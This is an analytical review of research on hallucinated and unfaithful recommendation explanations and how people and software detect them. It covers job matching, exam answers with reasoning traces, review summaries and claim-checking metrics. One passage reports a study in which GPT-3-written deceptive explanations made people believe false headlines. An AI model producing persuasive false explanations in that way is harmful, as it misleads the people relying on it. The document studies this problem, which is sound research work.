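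There are good reasons to be cautious about both rows. The paper does not make clear whether the percentages count people or judgments, and it does not give the underlying numbers. Parts of its discussion also contradict its results. For example, according to the discussion, the warning made the simplest explanations less persuasive, but their average persuasiveness rose from 1.61 to 1.94 on a three-point scale.

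The ratings in this study also differ from what the Wardatzky study might suggest. People who were not warned rated inaccurate texts lower than accurate ones on all seven qualities measured. Trust was 2.08 for accurate texts and 1.51 for inaccurate ones, and satisfaction was 1.94 and 1.31. Participants evidently reacted to something in the texts, even when they did not report an error.

The kind of error probably explains much of the contrast. PLM's mistakes included linking an actor to a film he was never in, and linking a user to a film by a relation that makes sense only between a film and an actor. A reader can catch such mistakes with general knowledge, or because the sentence is nonsense. gpt-oss produced fluent inventions about a stranger's private tastes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* finds the same split in wider research on AI explanations, where incorrect explanations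 raised trust in some studies and nonsensical ones damaged it in others. In the Balloccu study, the accurate and inaccurate texts also came from different sources, one set written by people and the other by software, so readers may have reacted partly to clumsy writing.

### Nobody seems to have tested people on their own recommendations

Participants in Balloccu and colleagues' study had to judge claims about a profile they had just received. Users know far more about their own viewing, but no published study seems to have measured how well they can tell true explanations of their own recommendations from invented ones. Two studies come close enough to show that this could be measured.

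In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a video platform surveyed thousands of its users in the United States. The researchers had sorted each person's recent viewing into groups of similar videos, and a language model had labelled each group. Each participant saw three videos from one of their groups, and those who remembered watching them then saw the group's label. More than 80% said the label summarised their history very or extremely closely, and 71% said they were strongly interested in more videos on the topic.

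This is reassuring about the labels, but it does not show whether people would notice wrong ones, because the survey report does not mention any deliberately wrong labels. If 80% of people would also accept a label made from a stranger's history, their approval would not be evidence that the labels are accurate. This is a real possibility when labels are vague, since almost anyone can recognise themselves in "funny videos".

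*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), a study by researchers at the music service Deezer, also used false texts. The researchers collected a year of listening data from each of 64 colleagues. Three language models wrote a total of 12 descriptions of each participant's taste, and participants rated how well the descriptions fit them, with false profiles for comparison. Employees of a music company may know their own habits unusually well, and a taste profile is not an explanation, because it gives no reason for choosing a particular song. But the same method would work for explanations with few changes.

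In a suitable experiment, researchers could take a real recommendation for each participant and write a grounded explanation that cites a film she watched and liked. They could then create a hallucinated version of the same length and tone by replacing that film with one she has never seen. Each participant would see only one version from each pair and say whether it was accurate. A second set of hallucinated versions could keep the film but change the reason, for instance by praising a quality she dislikes. Comparing d′ for the two sets would show whether people notice invented tastes as readily as invented facts. The experiment could not test whether people notice a false account of why the system made the recommendation, because users cannot check that.

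Services could also make explanations easier to check, for example by linking each claim about the user to the relevant entry in her viewing history. Evidence from outside recommendation suggests that this would help users but lower the company's ratings. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who got web search results alongside a language model's answers were better at detecting hallucinations. They also gave the system lower ratings once they learned that its answers were inaccurate.

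## Do explanations help people reject bad advice? Job matching and other tests of decisions

To find out what people do with a recommendation, which satisfaction ratings and error reports do not show, researchers need a choice with a known better option. They can then check whether an explanation led people towards it. Few studies of recommendations have done this, probably because taste in films has no right answer. Job matching comes closer, because recruitment sites record which candidates and employers ended up matched.

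### Job matching with real and random explanations

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, tested ten job seekers, ten recruiters and ten company representatives in the Netherlands. Each participant picked the best match from five recommendations for an imaginary candidate or company. Everyone did this twice with the same five options, once with real explanations and once with random ones, in random order.

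The candidates and vacancies came from Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site that records whether the two sides ignored each other, looked at each other's details, made contact or matched. The researchers used these records to score each choice from 0 to 3, with higher scores for better matches.

The recommender searched a knowledge graph that linked candidates and vacancies through skills, industries and past jobs. It gave each link an attention weight, a number meant to show how much the link counted. For a real explanation, the software took the three paths with the highest weights, drew them as a graph and a bar chart, and had ChatGPT put them into words. For a random explanation, it replaced the weights with random ones. The random explanations were therefore unfaithful to the recommender, but they contained the same true facts about the candidate and the vacancy as the real ones.

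| Measure | Random explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time to decide | 366 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

With real explanations, people gave slightly higher ratings and decided slightly faster, but their choices were slightly worse. None of the differences was significant.

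The interviews suggest why the weights mattered so little. The texts expressed the weights in phrases such as "very important" or "somewhat important", and most people missed changes in this wording. Recruiters and company representatives often chose a candidate with experience similar to the vacancy. They described that experience as the system's main argument even when the random explanation had given it a below-average weight. Many participants took facts about the candidate from the text and weighed them themselves.

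Some participants who did look at the weights were misled by them. One chose the wrong candidate because the graph showed a thicker line to that person. In the real graphs, a single path could have more than 90% of the weight, while the random weights were fairly even and left more room for the participant's own judgment. Attention weights also have no plus or minus sign, so a thick line could represent a strong argument against the match. An explanation can therefore show the recommender's weights correctly and still lead people to a bad choice.

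### What a null result from 30 people can mean

Schellingerhout and colleagues tested each of the three groups separately, comparing ten scores with ten others each time. A test that small reliably detects only differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is about 2.6 points on the ten-point scale for the recruiters' trust ratings. The tests would probably have missed a smaller effect, even one that would matter in practice.

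Pooling the groups allows a more informative comparison, between 30 scores with real explanations and 30 with random ones. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 1.2 points for the difference in trust, so real explanations could have raised trust by a full point. For correctness, the interval is about −0.7 to 0.1, which makes a sizeable improvement unlikely.

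The researchers also used a test meant for two separate groups, although each person had made both choices. Only seven participants changed their choice between rounds, and the averages imply that these seven scored nine points fewer in total with real explanations. A simple paired test would give p = 0.016 if all seven did worse, but p = 0.125 if one of them did better. So the harm might be real, but we can't tell from the published figures.

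Using the same five options twice made any effect harder to find, because people who had decided in the first round mostly confirmed their choice in the second. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show whether explanations help with job matching at all. Changing the stated importance of the same facts made little difference to these 30 people. That fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers cannot judge faithfulness, but supports it only weakly because the two versions of the text were so similar.

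*The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* describes an online experiment with a mock job-matching algorithm called JobMatcher. The job match contained faults that could damage trust, and different groups of participants got different explanations of these faults. The explanations had limited effect on trust in the algorithm or understanding of the match. Trust is an imperfect guide to people's decisions, though, because someone can keep trusting an algorithm in general and still turn down a particular bad match.

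### Outside recommenders: exam answers with arguments for and against

Exam questions have an answer key, which makes bad advice easy to define. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people answers to science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

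The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the full "reasoning trace", the text R1 produced before answering, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that trace. For the fourth group, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument that the answer was right, and for the fifth it wrote arguments both for and against the answer.

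In the table below, d′ is calculated from the two acceptance rates. A higher value means that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |
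| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more of the wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided group did, as measured by d′. Palod and colleagues also state that explanations increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest (47.3%) in the group without an explanation.

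People who saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when following bad advice is harmful. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point gap from the group that saw no explanation is about one standard error. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a larger trial.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. Participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, although a different model had written it afterwards. The full reasoning, the only text R1 itself produced on the way to the answer, did worst. (Even that text may not reflect the computation faithfully.)

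When people called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Either way, the ratings are not good evidence that the reasoning helped people judge.

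### Placebo explanations in energy forecasting

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on explanations of energy forecasts. The readers were language models, not people, so the results are at most weak evidence about how people behave.

A forecasting program predicted a French household's weekly electricity consumption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used Shapley values to write explanations of its forecasts. Both models then answered questions about the forecasts, with or without the explanations. The experiments covered 60 weeks and produced 2,730 judgments.

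| Task | Correct without a text | Correct with a text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how changing the inputs would change the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate a new error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
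| Recognise a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The placebo looked like an explanation but was written for a different week's forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that a text raises confidence whatever its content.

The evidence for this is weak. The increase with the placebo was not quite significant (p = 0.051), and adding a text in the first experiment did not significantly raise confidence either (p = 0.62). The experiments in the first four rows of the table were too imprecise to rule out modest gains from the texts. In the first two rows, the models got the same information without a text, yet their accuracy differed by 3.3 points, about as much as most of the supposed effects.

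The clearest result comes from the corrupted data, where the models caught half as many bad forecasts with an explanation as without one. The researchers had altered the record of past consumption to show low consumption in cold weeks and high consumption in warm weeks, then run the forecasting program again. The explanations described how the program had used these numbers but included no warning that the numbers were implausible.

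The models also raised fewer false alarms with a text, wrongly flagging 1.7% of the reliable forecasts instead of 5%. Their ability to tell good forecasts from bad therefore hardly changed (d′ was 1.12 without a text and 1.08 with one), but the texts made them less likely to flag forecasts of either kind. This would still be dangerous for an operator who relies on the models to catch failures.

A recommender can fail in the same way. Suppose a service recommends a horror film to a woman because her teenage son has been watching horror films on her account. An explanation that cites those films would be faithful, but the recommendation would be bad. Unlike the models in the energy experiment, she could spot the problem at once because she knows what she has watched.

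### False verdicts with reasons attached

Danry and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to accept an AI's wrong verdict when it comes with a reason. Their 589 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

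A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by a further 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the reason added considerably to it.

Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, perhaps partly because people already leaned towards the truth. An honest explanation would then have less room to change their beliefs, even if it were equally convincing. The researchers also chose the most suitable explanations from several drafts and checked them by hand, so the experiment tested well-made false explanations rather than typical hallucinations.

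Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the reason did not support the verdict than when it did, so faulty logic seemed to offer some protection. But the estimate was also negative for true headlines (−0.31, not significant), where lower belief means that people were more misled. It is therefore not clear that participants were spotting the faulty logic.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations make people more likely to follow advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on a study in which AI recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a narrative explanation made the evaluators follow the advice more often but did not improve the outcome.

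Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite effect on compliance in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked people whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, plausible ones with little connection to the AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when they got a bogus explanation than when they got none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, and a weak reason may have given them something to disagree with.

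### Review summaries and the 60% hallucination figure

Shopping is closer to recommendation, because a review summary can also persuade someone to choose a product. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the original.

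In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or summaries of those reviews. They said whether they would buy each product, but did not actually buy anything. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, so people who read summaries were about 62% more likely to say yes.

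The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. This is a sensible way to test whether a change of tone can affect decisions, but we can learn little from it about the effect of an average summary.

Such cases were rare in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). Four models each summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews, and only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries changed the tone from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. A typical change of tone might therefore make people less keen to buy.

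The 60% figure comes from a different task, with no products or shoppers. The researchers asked language models whether news items from after their training data ended were true. The earlier version used 2,801 real news descriptions and a negation of each. It counted a model as correct only if the model accepted the real item and rejected the negated one.

If the final figure of 60.33% uses the same scoring, it is a failure rate for pairs of questions. A model that guessed at random would fail 75% of the pairs. The figure doesn't mean that 60% of the models' texts contained invented facts, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of the summaries. A model summarising a review has the review in its prompt, whereas the fact-checking models had no source for the news.

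In the summaries, the study reported in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* mainly measured a change of tone, which can mislead a shopper even if every sentence is accurate. The study did not count invented claims in the summaries or ask shoppers to look for any. But the headline combines two findings by adding "despite alarming 60% hallucination rate", so a reader could easily conclude that most of the summaries were made up and that shoppers believed them.

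### People liked film explanations better without the drawbacks

Listing drawbacks might protect people from one-sided persuasion, but it can also make people like the explanations less. Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, asked 129 people to rate eight explanations of popular films, which ChatGPT drafted and the researchers edited. Half the explanations listed three attractive features, and the rest listed two followed by a mild drawback, such as slow pacing or graphic violence.

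| Measure (1 to 5) | Only positive | With a drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Effectiveness | 3.44 | 3.18 |

The purely positive texts did better on every measure, with small to medium effects. The drawback always came at the end, after "However", and several participants said this left a bad impression. One wrote that when they see a negative ending, "instantly I check out and don't really want to watch it". The texts with a drawback also listed one fewer attractive feature, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding a drawback from that of removing a strength.

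Still, a warning about the violence in *Inglourious Basterds* is useful if it puts off someone who hates violence. The lower transparency score also makes sense, because participants rated whether they understood why the film was recommended, and violence was not a reason to recommend it.

None of the texts could have been a true account of a recommendation. In the published examples, both kinds of text included the claim that the features matched films "you've watched before", although the researchers had no viewing data. People gave fairly good ratings despite the invented history, as they did in the Wardatzky study.

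These results are compatible with those of Palod and colleagues. In the exam study, too, more people called the purely positive argument helpful (83% against 72%), but those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues asked participants to judge only the style and clarity of the text, not whether the film suited them, so their study could not show whether mentioning drawbacks improves choices.

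Tintarev and Masthoff's test of effectiveness, in which people rate a film before and after watching it, could show whether explanations that mention drawbacks improve people's choices. If they did, a service would still have to decide whether better choices are worth lower satisfaction with the explanation.

### How far stakes and prior knowledge limit the comparison

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that people prefer purely positive explanations when little is at stake, since a viewer can turn off a disappointing film. They cite earlier research in which people responded well to two-sided explanations of hotel recommendations. But another study they cite found no significant difference for restaurants, where a bad choice also costs money. None of these experiments compared the same kinds of text at different stakes, so the idea is plausible but untested.

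Choosing a job is a major decision, but participants in Schellingerhout and colleagues' study chose for imaginary people and lost nothing if they chose badly. Participants in Palod and colleagues' exam study could gain only $2, but the money depended on their judgments, which may have given them a stronger reason to think carefully than participants in the job study had.

Prior knowledge probably matters more. Recruiters could judge a candidate's experience themselves, so they could ignore the system's weights. Most people in the exam study could not check the answer, so they had to rely on the text they were given. People who said they could not solve a problem were right 47% of the time without an explanation and 57% of the time with arguments for and against. For people who said they knew the answer, the figures were 80% and 62%. Two-sided arguments may help people who cannot judge the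 answer themselves but make knowledgeable people doubt themselves, although the second group was probably small.

In the Danry study, however, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were more likely to believe a false headline when a deceptive explanation supported it. They may have been overconfident, or the explanation may have made them feel better informed, since they seem to have rated their knowledge after reading it.

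People who receive film recommendations are like the recruiters when an explanation describes their own taste, and like the exam participants when it describes a film they have not seen.

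## Checking claims against reviews, item data and user history

A person who has not used a product cannot check most of what an explanation claims about it, but software can compare the claims with records. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) compared explanations from six systems with customers' Amazon reviews. At best, the reviews supported about a third of a system's claims. The other claims could still be true, because a review mentions only a few facts about a product.

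### From a review to a list of claims

The six systems predict what a customer will like and dislike about a product. The data include the customer's review of that product, so Kabongo and Guigue could compare the prediction with it. They used reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and phones, with 164,000 to 293,000 in each category.

First, the language model Llama 3 8B split each review into statements, each giving one opinion about one aspect of the product. The prompt listed ten topics for the product category, such as fit and material for clothes, so that the model would leave out everything else. The model also labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral. In the paper's example, a customer reviews a sweater bought as a gift. The model keeps the cute design (positive), the cheap-feeling material (negative) and the accurate sizing (neutral), and drops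 the remarks about the gift and the brand.

An average review yielded about five statements. A fixed rule then joined the statements into a paragraph that lists what the user would appreciate, what they may dislike and what they seem indifferent to. These paragraphs were the ground truth.

Next, the researchers split each generated explanation into statements too, and a slightly newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, compared the two sides. Precision is the share of generated claims that the truth paragraph supports. Recall is the share of true statements that the generated explanation covers:

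precision = (1/n) × Σ f(generated claim, truth paragraph)

recall = (1/m) × Σ f(true statement, generated explanation)

Here *n* is the number of generated claims, *m* is the number of statements from the review, and *f* is the model's score for how well the text supports the claim, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Kabongo and Guigue repeated the comparison with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller program that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used it to compare every generated claim with every statement from the review, and kept the best score for each claim.

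### One supported claim out of four

Suppose a customer's review of a backpack contains five statements: the bag is roomy, the straps are comfortable, the zip sticks, the colour is darker than in the photo, and the bag fits under an aeroplane seat. A system has predicted four things about this purchase.

| Generated claim | In the customer's review | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| It holds a lot | supported | true |
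| It is waterproof | not mentioned | true |
| It has a laptop sleeve | not mentioned | false |
| The zip runs smoothly | contradicted | false, at least for this bag |

The review supports one of the four claims, so precision is 25%. The explanation covers one of the five expected statements, so recall is 20%. The three unsupported claims lower precision equally, although one is true, one is invented, and one is the opposite of what the customer found.

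A system can also get high precision by saying very little. If the explanation had been only "It is a good bag", a checker might accept it as supported by the customer's praise, giving a precision of 100%. But that sentence does not imply that the bag is roomy or has comfortable straps, so recall would be zero. Something like this may have happened with NRT, a 2017 system whose precision for phones was 11.1% but whose recall was only 0.4%.

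The NLI model also produced a "coherence" score, which is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. Many of the averages were negative, and Kabongo and Guigue conclude that the systems sometimes contradict the reviews directly. This is hard to confirm from the scores because each claim keeps only its highest one. The claim about the smooth zip should get roughly zero, since it contradicts one statement but is unrelated to those about the straps and the colour. A claim scores below zero only if the model rates contradiction as more likely than support for every statement it is compared with. The model may have rated some statements as contradictory just because they were different.

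### What the six systems scored

Precision ranged from 4.4% to 32.9% across the systems and categories. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 for the same systems.

The paper calls these precision figures "LLM-based" because a large language model does the checking. Only one of the six systems, XRec, uses a large language model to write the explanations, so the table lists it separately. XRec feeds information about the user and the item from collaborative filtering into Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Another system, PEPLER, adapts GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019. The other four do not build on a pre-trained language model, and one of them, NRT, has the lowest figure, 4.4%.

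| Category | Precision of the other five systems | XRec precision | XRec recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 4.4% to 23.3% | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Clothes | 21.0% to 27.3% | 29.6% | 27.9% |
| Beauty | 12.2% to 26.2% | 27.7% | 29.9% |
| Sports | 12.9% to 26.1% | 32.9% | 19.9% |
| Phones | 11.1% to 28.2% | 32.3% | 29.0% |

XRec had the highest precision in every category except toys, but its lead was small. Att2Seq, a network from 2017, was the best of the other five in every category. XRec uses a fluent language model, yet it was not much better than this much older network at predicting what a customer would write.

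The NLI model ranked the systems very differently from Llama 3.1. XRec came last, with a precision of 10% to 14%, in the four categories where Llama 3.1 had ranked it first. Kabongo and Guigue attribute such differences to the NLI model being given only one pair of statements at a time, while Llama 3.1 is given the whole paragraph. Another possible cause is that Llama models wrote XRec's explanations, extracted the truth set and did the checking, so Llama 3.1 may have favoured familiar wording. The paper does not compare either checker with human judgments of the same claims, so we can't tell which ranking is right. Most claims lacked support according to both checkers.

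These results are also weak evidence about current models. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote explanations for hotels and instant coffee from prompts that included a verified fact about each item, such as a hotel's sustainability certificate. GPT-5.2, from a different company than the writing model, classified the sustainability claim as supported by the fact in 99.2% of explanations and contradicted in none. The newer model only partly explains the difference, because restating a fact from the prompt is much easier than predicting a stranger's opinion, and the audit covered only sustainability claims.

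### Why similarity scores miss false claims

BERTScore compares two texts by using a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "The zip runs smoothly" and "the zip sticks" have the same subject and share some words, so they would score well even though they contradict each other.

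The raw scores also sound more impressive than they are. BERTScore's developers acknowledge in release notes reproduced by PyUp that good and bad examples get very similar scores when the measure uses RoBERTa, its usual language model for English. Someone in the forum thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?* asks about a score of 0.86 for "who are you" and "look at the dogs".

The developers therefore added an option to rescale the scores:

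rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

Here *b* is a typical raw score for unrelated sentences. The documentation on CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13* page gives an example in which a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies that *b* is about 0.83. Kabongo and Guigue do not say which language model their BERTScore used. If it was the usual one, their range of 0.81 to 0.90 would become −0.13 to 0.41, and the weakest systems' explanations would match the ground truth no better than unrelated sentences match each other. The contrast between high similarity and low precision would then be partly due to the scale used for the similarity scores.

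Similarity scores have a more serious problem that rescaling does not fix, which is that they ignore whether an explanation gets the user's likes and dislikes right. *Disentangling Likes and Dislikes in Personalized Generative Explainable Recommendation* (Shimizu, Wada and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who loves a film's storyline but is dissatisfied with its visual quality. An explanation that swaps the two reverses the user's opinion while keeping almost every word the same.

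Shimizu and colleagues measured how often this kind of error goes unnoticed. GPT-4o-mini summarised customers' reviews in at most 15 words and listed what the customers liked and disliked. The researchers then checked whether each generated explanation had the same overall sentiment as the summary: positive, negative or mixed. On film reviews, the best system matched the sentiment 60% of the time and the worst 28%, but their BERTScores were close, at 0.89 and 0.84. When the researchers gave one system the customer's actual rating, its match rate rose from 57% to 63%, while its BERTScore rose only from 0.890 to 0.892.

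They suspect that BERTScore was high for every system because the reference texts follow a similar format ("user likes ... but dislikes ..."), which a system can easily copy. Kabongo and Guigue's truth paragraphs also have a fixed format. In their study, XRec had some of the lowest similarity scores but usually had the highest precision, as measured with Llama 3.1.

### A review is a narrow source of truth

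Kabongo and Guigue compare each explanation with one customer's review. Low precision in this comparison can't establish that hallucination is frequent, although they describe it as a sign of that. Checking a claim that the backpack is waterproof requires a product specification, and a claim about the customer's taste could draw on all her earlier reviews. In this report, an explanation is hallucinated only if it makes a claim that none of this evidence supports.

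Low recall is also hard to interpret. Five of the systems receive little more than an identification number for the user and one for the product. Even a friend who knew everything about the customer and the product could not guess which five things the customer would mention in a review. The paper does not test how another customer's genuine review of the same product would score if it were treated as a generated explanation, which would be a useful comparison. If that review also had a precision of about 30%, a system with the same score would be doing as well as a person who had used the product.

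Reviews are also written after the purchase, so they may not give the reason for it. *REASONER* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who buys an iPhone for its brand and then complains about the price in a review. A truth set made from that review would count "You like the brand" as unsupported, although it was the reason for the purchase.

Chen and colleagues collected data from about 3,000 people who used a purpose-built video site. Before watching a video, participants selected the features that made them want to watch it, mostly from short tags. Afterwards, they selected the features that were most informative and those that satisfied them most. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two selections share divided by the total number of different tags in the two. For example, two selections of three tags that share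 two would score 2/4, or 0.5.

The average overlap between reasons for watching and satisfying features was only 0.36. Most of the difference probably came from asking a different question or from people choosing tags inconsistently. Timing can't be the main cause, because even the two selections people made after watching overlapped by only 0.41. The result still fits the idea that people's reasons before a choice differ from their opinions after it.

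Chen and colleagues give the example of a Tom Cruise fan who might click on a video because he is in it, even though he appears only briefly and Chris Pine is the lead. An explanation that mentions only Cruise is factual and probably persuasive, but it tells her less about the video than one that mentions Pine, and it could lead her to a video she doesn't enjoy.

Colas, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-grounded Natural Language Recommendation Explanation*, note that reviews are often subjective and thin, and that new products have none. Their system instead combines item features from a knowledge graph with the user's purchase history. This provides evidence for objective claims, but catalogue data cannot confirm claims about how a product holds up in use, such as that a zip sticks after a month.

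### Choosing statements instead of writing them

If language models make unsupported claims in explanations, a service could instead use software to select statements that customers have already made. *Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) proposes this and provides STAR, a large set of statements for testing it, made from four of the same Amazon categories.

One language model extracts statements from the reviews, and a second discards any that don't describe the product or that combine several opinions. Other software merges paraphrases, so that "the product is perfect for preschoolers" and "the product is suitable for preschool" count as the same statement. For toys, merging reduced the number of different statements from 473,000 to 282,000. A ranking program then orders the statements for each user and product, and the top few become the explanation.

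The second language model reduced the share of extracted statements that people judged to contain more than one opinion from between 14% and 33%, depending on the category, to between 6% and 19%. Kabongo and Guigue's earlier study did not have this second step, so some of the claims it checked may have failed because only one of the two opinions in them had support.

Selection does not always eliminate hallucination, although Kabongo and colleagues write that it does so "by construction". One reason is that the result depends on where the statements come from. In one version of the task, the program chooses among statements about every product, so it could tell a customer that a toy's stickers look great when the toy has no stickers. The other version restricts the choice to statements about the recommended product.

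Even then, the extracted statements can contain errors or contradict the review. In one example from the paper, they describe the same product as suitable for children aged three to five, too difficult for a three-year-old, too easy for a five-year-old, and a 1,000-piece jigsaw. The paper reports how many statements are explanatory and how many express a single opinion, but not how many are faithful to the review. Even a faithful statement can be false if the reviewer was mistaken.

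Selecting true statements also does not establish which ones matter to a particular user. The table shows how many of the top five statements about the recommended product appeared in the user's own review.

| How the program chose | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.4% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Most frequent in the product's earlier reviews | 6.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
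| Most frequent in the user's earlier reviews | 17.8% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| ExpGCN, a trained neural network | 11.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 9.9% |

Counting what the user had said before worked as well as the trained network, and much better for toys. This may reflect people's writing habits more than their tastes. One extracted statement, for example, is "the product is a toy", which would match many toy reviews without giving anyone a reason to buy.

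The row for random choice helps with interpreting the earlier study. Apart from extraction errors, every one of those statements came from a real review of the product, but fewer than one in ten matched what the particular customer wrote. The figures are not directly comparable with XRec's 23% to 33%, because matching was stricter here and two statements matched only if they belonged to the same group of paraphrases. But they show that claims can have low precision against a single review even when customers really made them about the product.

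Surprisingly, the most frequent statements about a product did worse than random ones, probably because the pool included statements from the review the program was trying to predict. Many of these would have been new, and a ranking by past frequency puts new statements last, while a random choice sometimes picks them. A live service could not include a review that the customer has yet to write, so its results would probably be worse.

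The approach would also replace personalized explanations with a short list of statements such as "the product is easy to open". These would have no connection to the user's own history, which people in several of the user studies liked to see in explanations. About a quarter of the distinct statements about toys are negative, so the list could include "the product breaks after some use" unless the service filtered it out. Kabongo and colleagues did not ask people to rate such lists, so nobody knows how much less satisfied users would be with them.

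### Two checks: the item and the user

Checking claims against item data cannot catch preference inconsistency, because the item really has the features mentioned. Wang defines this failure using sets, so software can measure it. *G* is the set of features an explanation mentions, *I* is the set of the item's true features, and *H* is the set of features the user has liked in the past. The function *g* measures how interested the user is in a feature, and τ is the lowest value that counts as interest.

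An explanation contains a factual hallucination if it mentions a feature (in *G*) that is not among the item's features (*I*). It is preference-inconsistent if it mentions a feature *f* that is not in the user's history (*H*) and whose closeness to her tastes, *g(f)*, is below the threshold τ. The threshold allows for new interests, since a feature the user has never mentioned can still be a good reason if it is close enough to her tastes.

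Nobody can observe *g* directly, so Wang estimates it. A text-analysis tool called Sentires extracts features and opinions from the user's past reviews, and the features with positive opinions form *H*. Another language model turns every feature into a list of numbers. Wang averages the lists for *H* and calculates how similar each feature in the explanation is to that average, with τ set at 0.4.

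Wang's two error rates are the average share of an explanation's features that fail the item check and the average share that fail the user check. The following example shows how they can differ. A reader from one of Wang's examples has *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* in their history, and the system recommends *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*, a novel about a lonely office worker. Suppose the explanation praises the novel's awkward heroine, gentle humour and portrait of office life. The similarity values below are made up.

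| Feature | True of the book | Liked in past reviews | Similarity to her tastes | User check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward heroine | yes | no | 0.55 | pass |
| Gentle humour | yes | yes | not needed | pass |
| Office life | yes | no | 0.22 | fail |

The item error rate is 0 out of 3, and the user error rate is 1 out of 3. The explanation contains no factual hallucination, but it is preference-inconsistent because it gives office life as a reason for this reader to choose the book.

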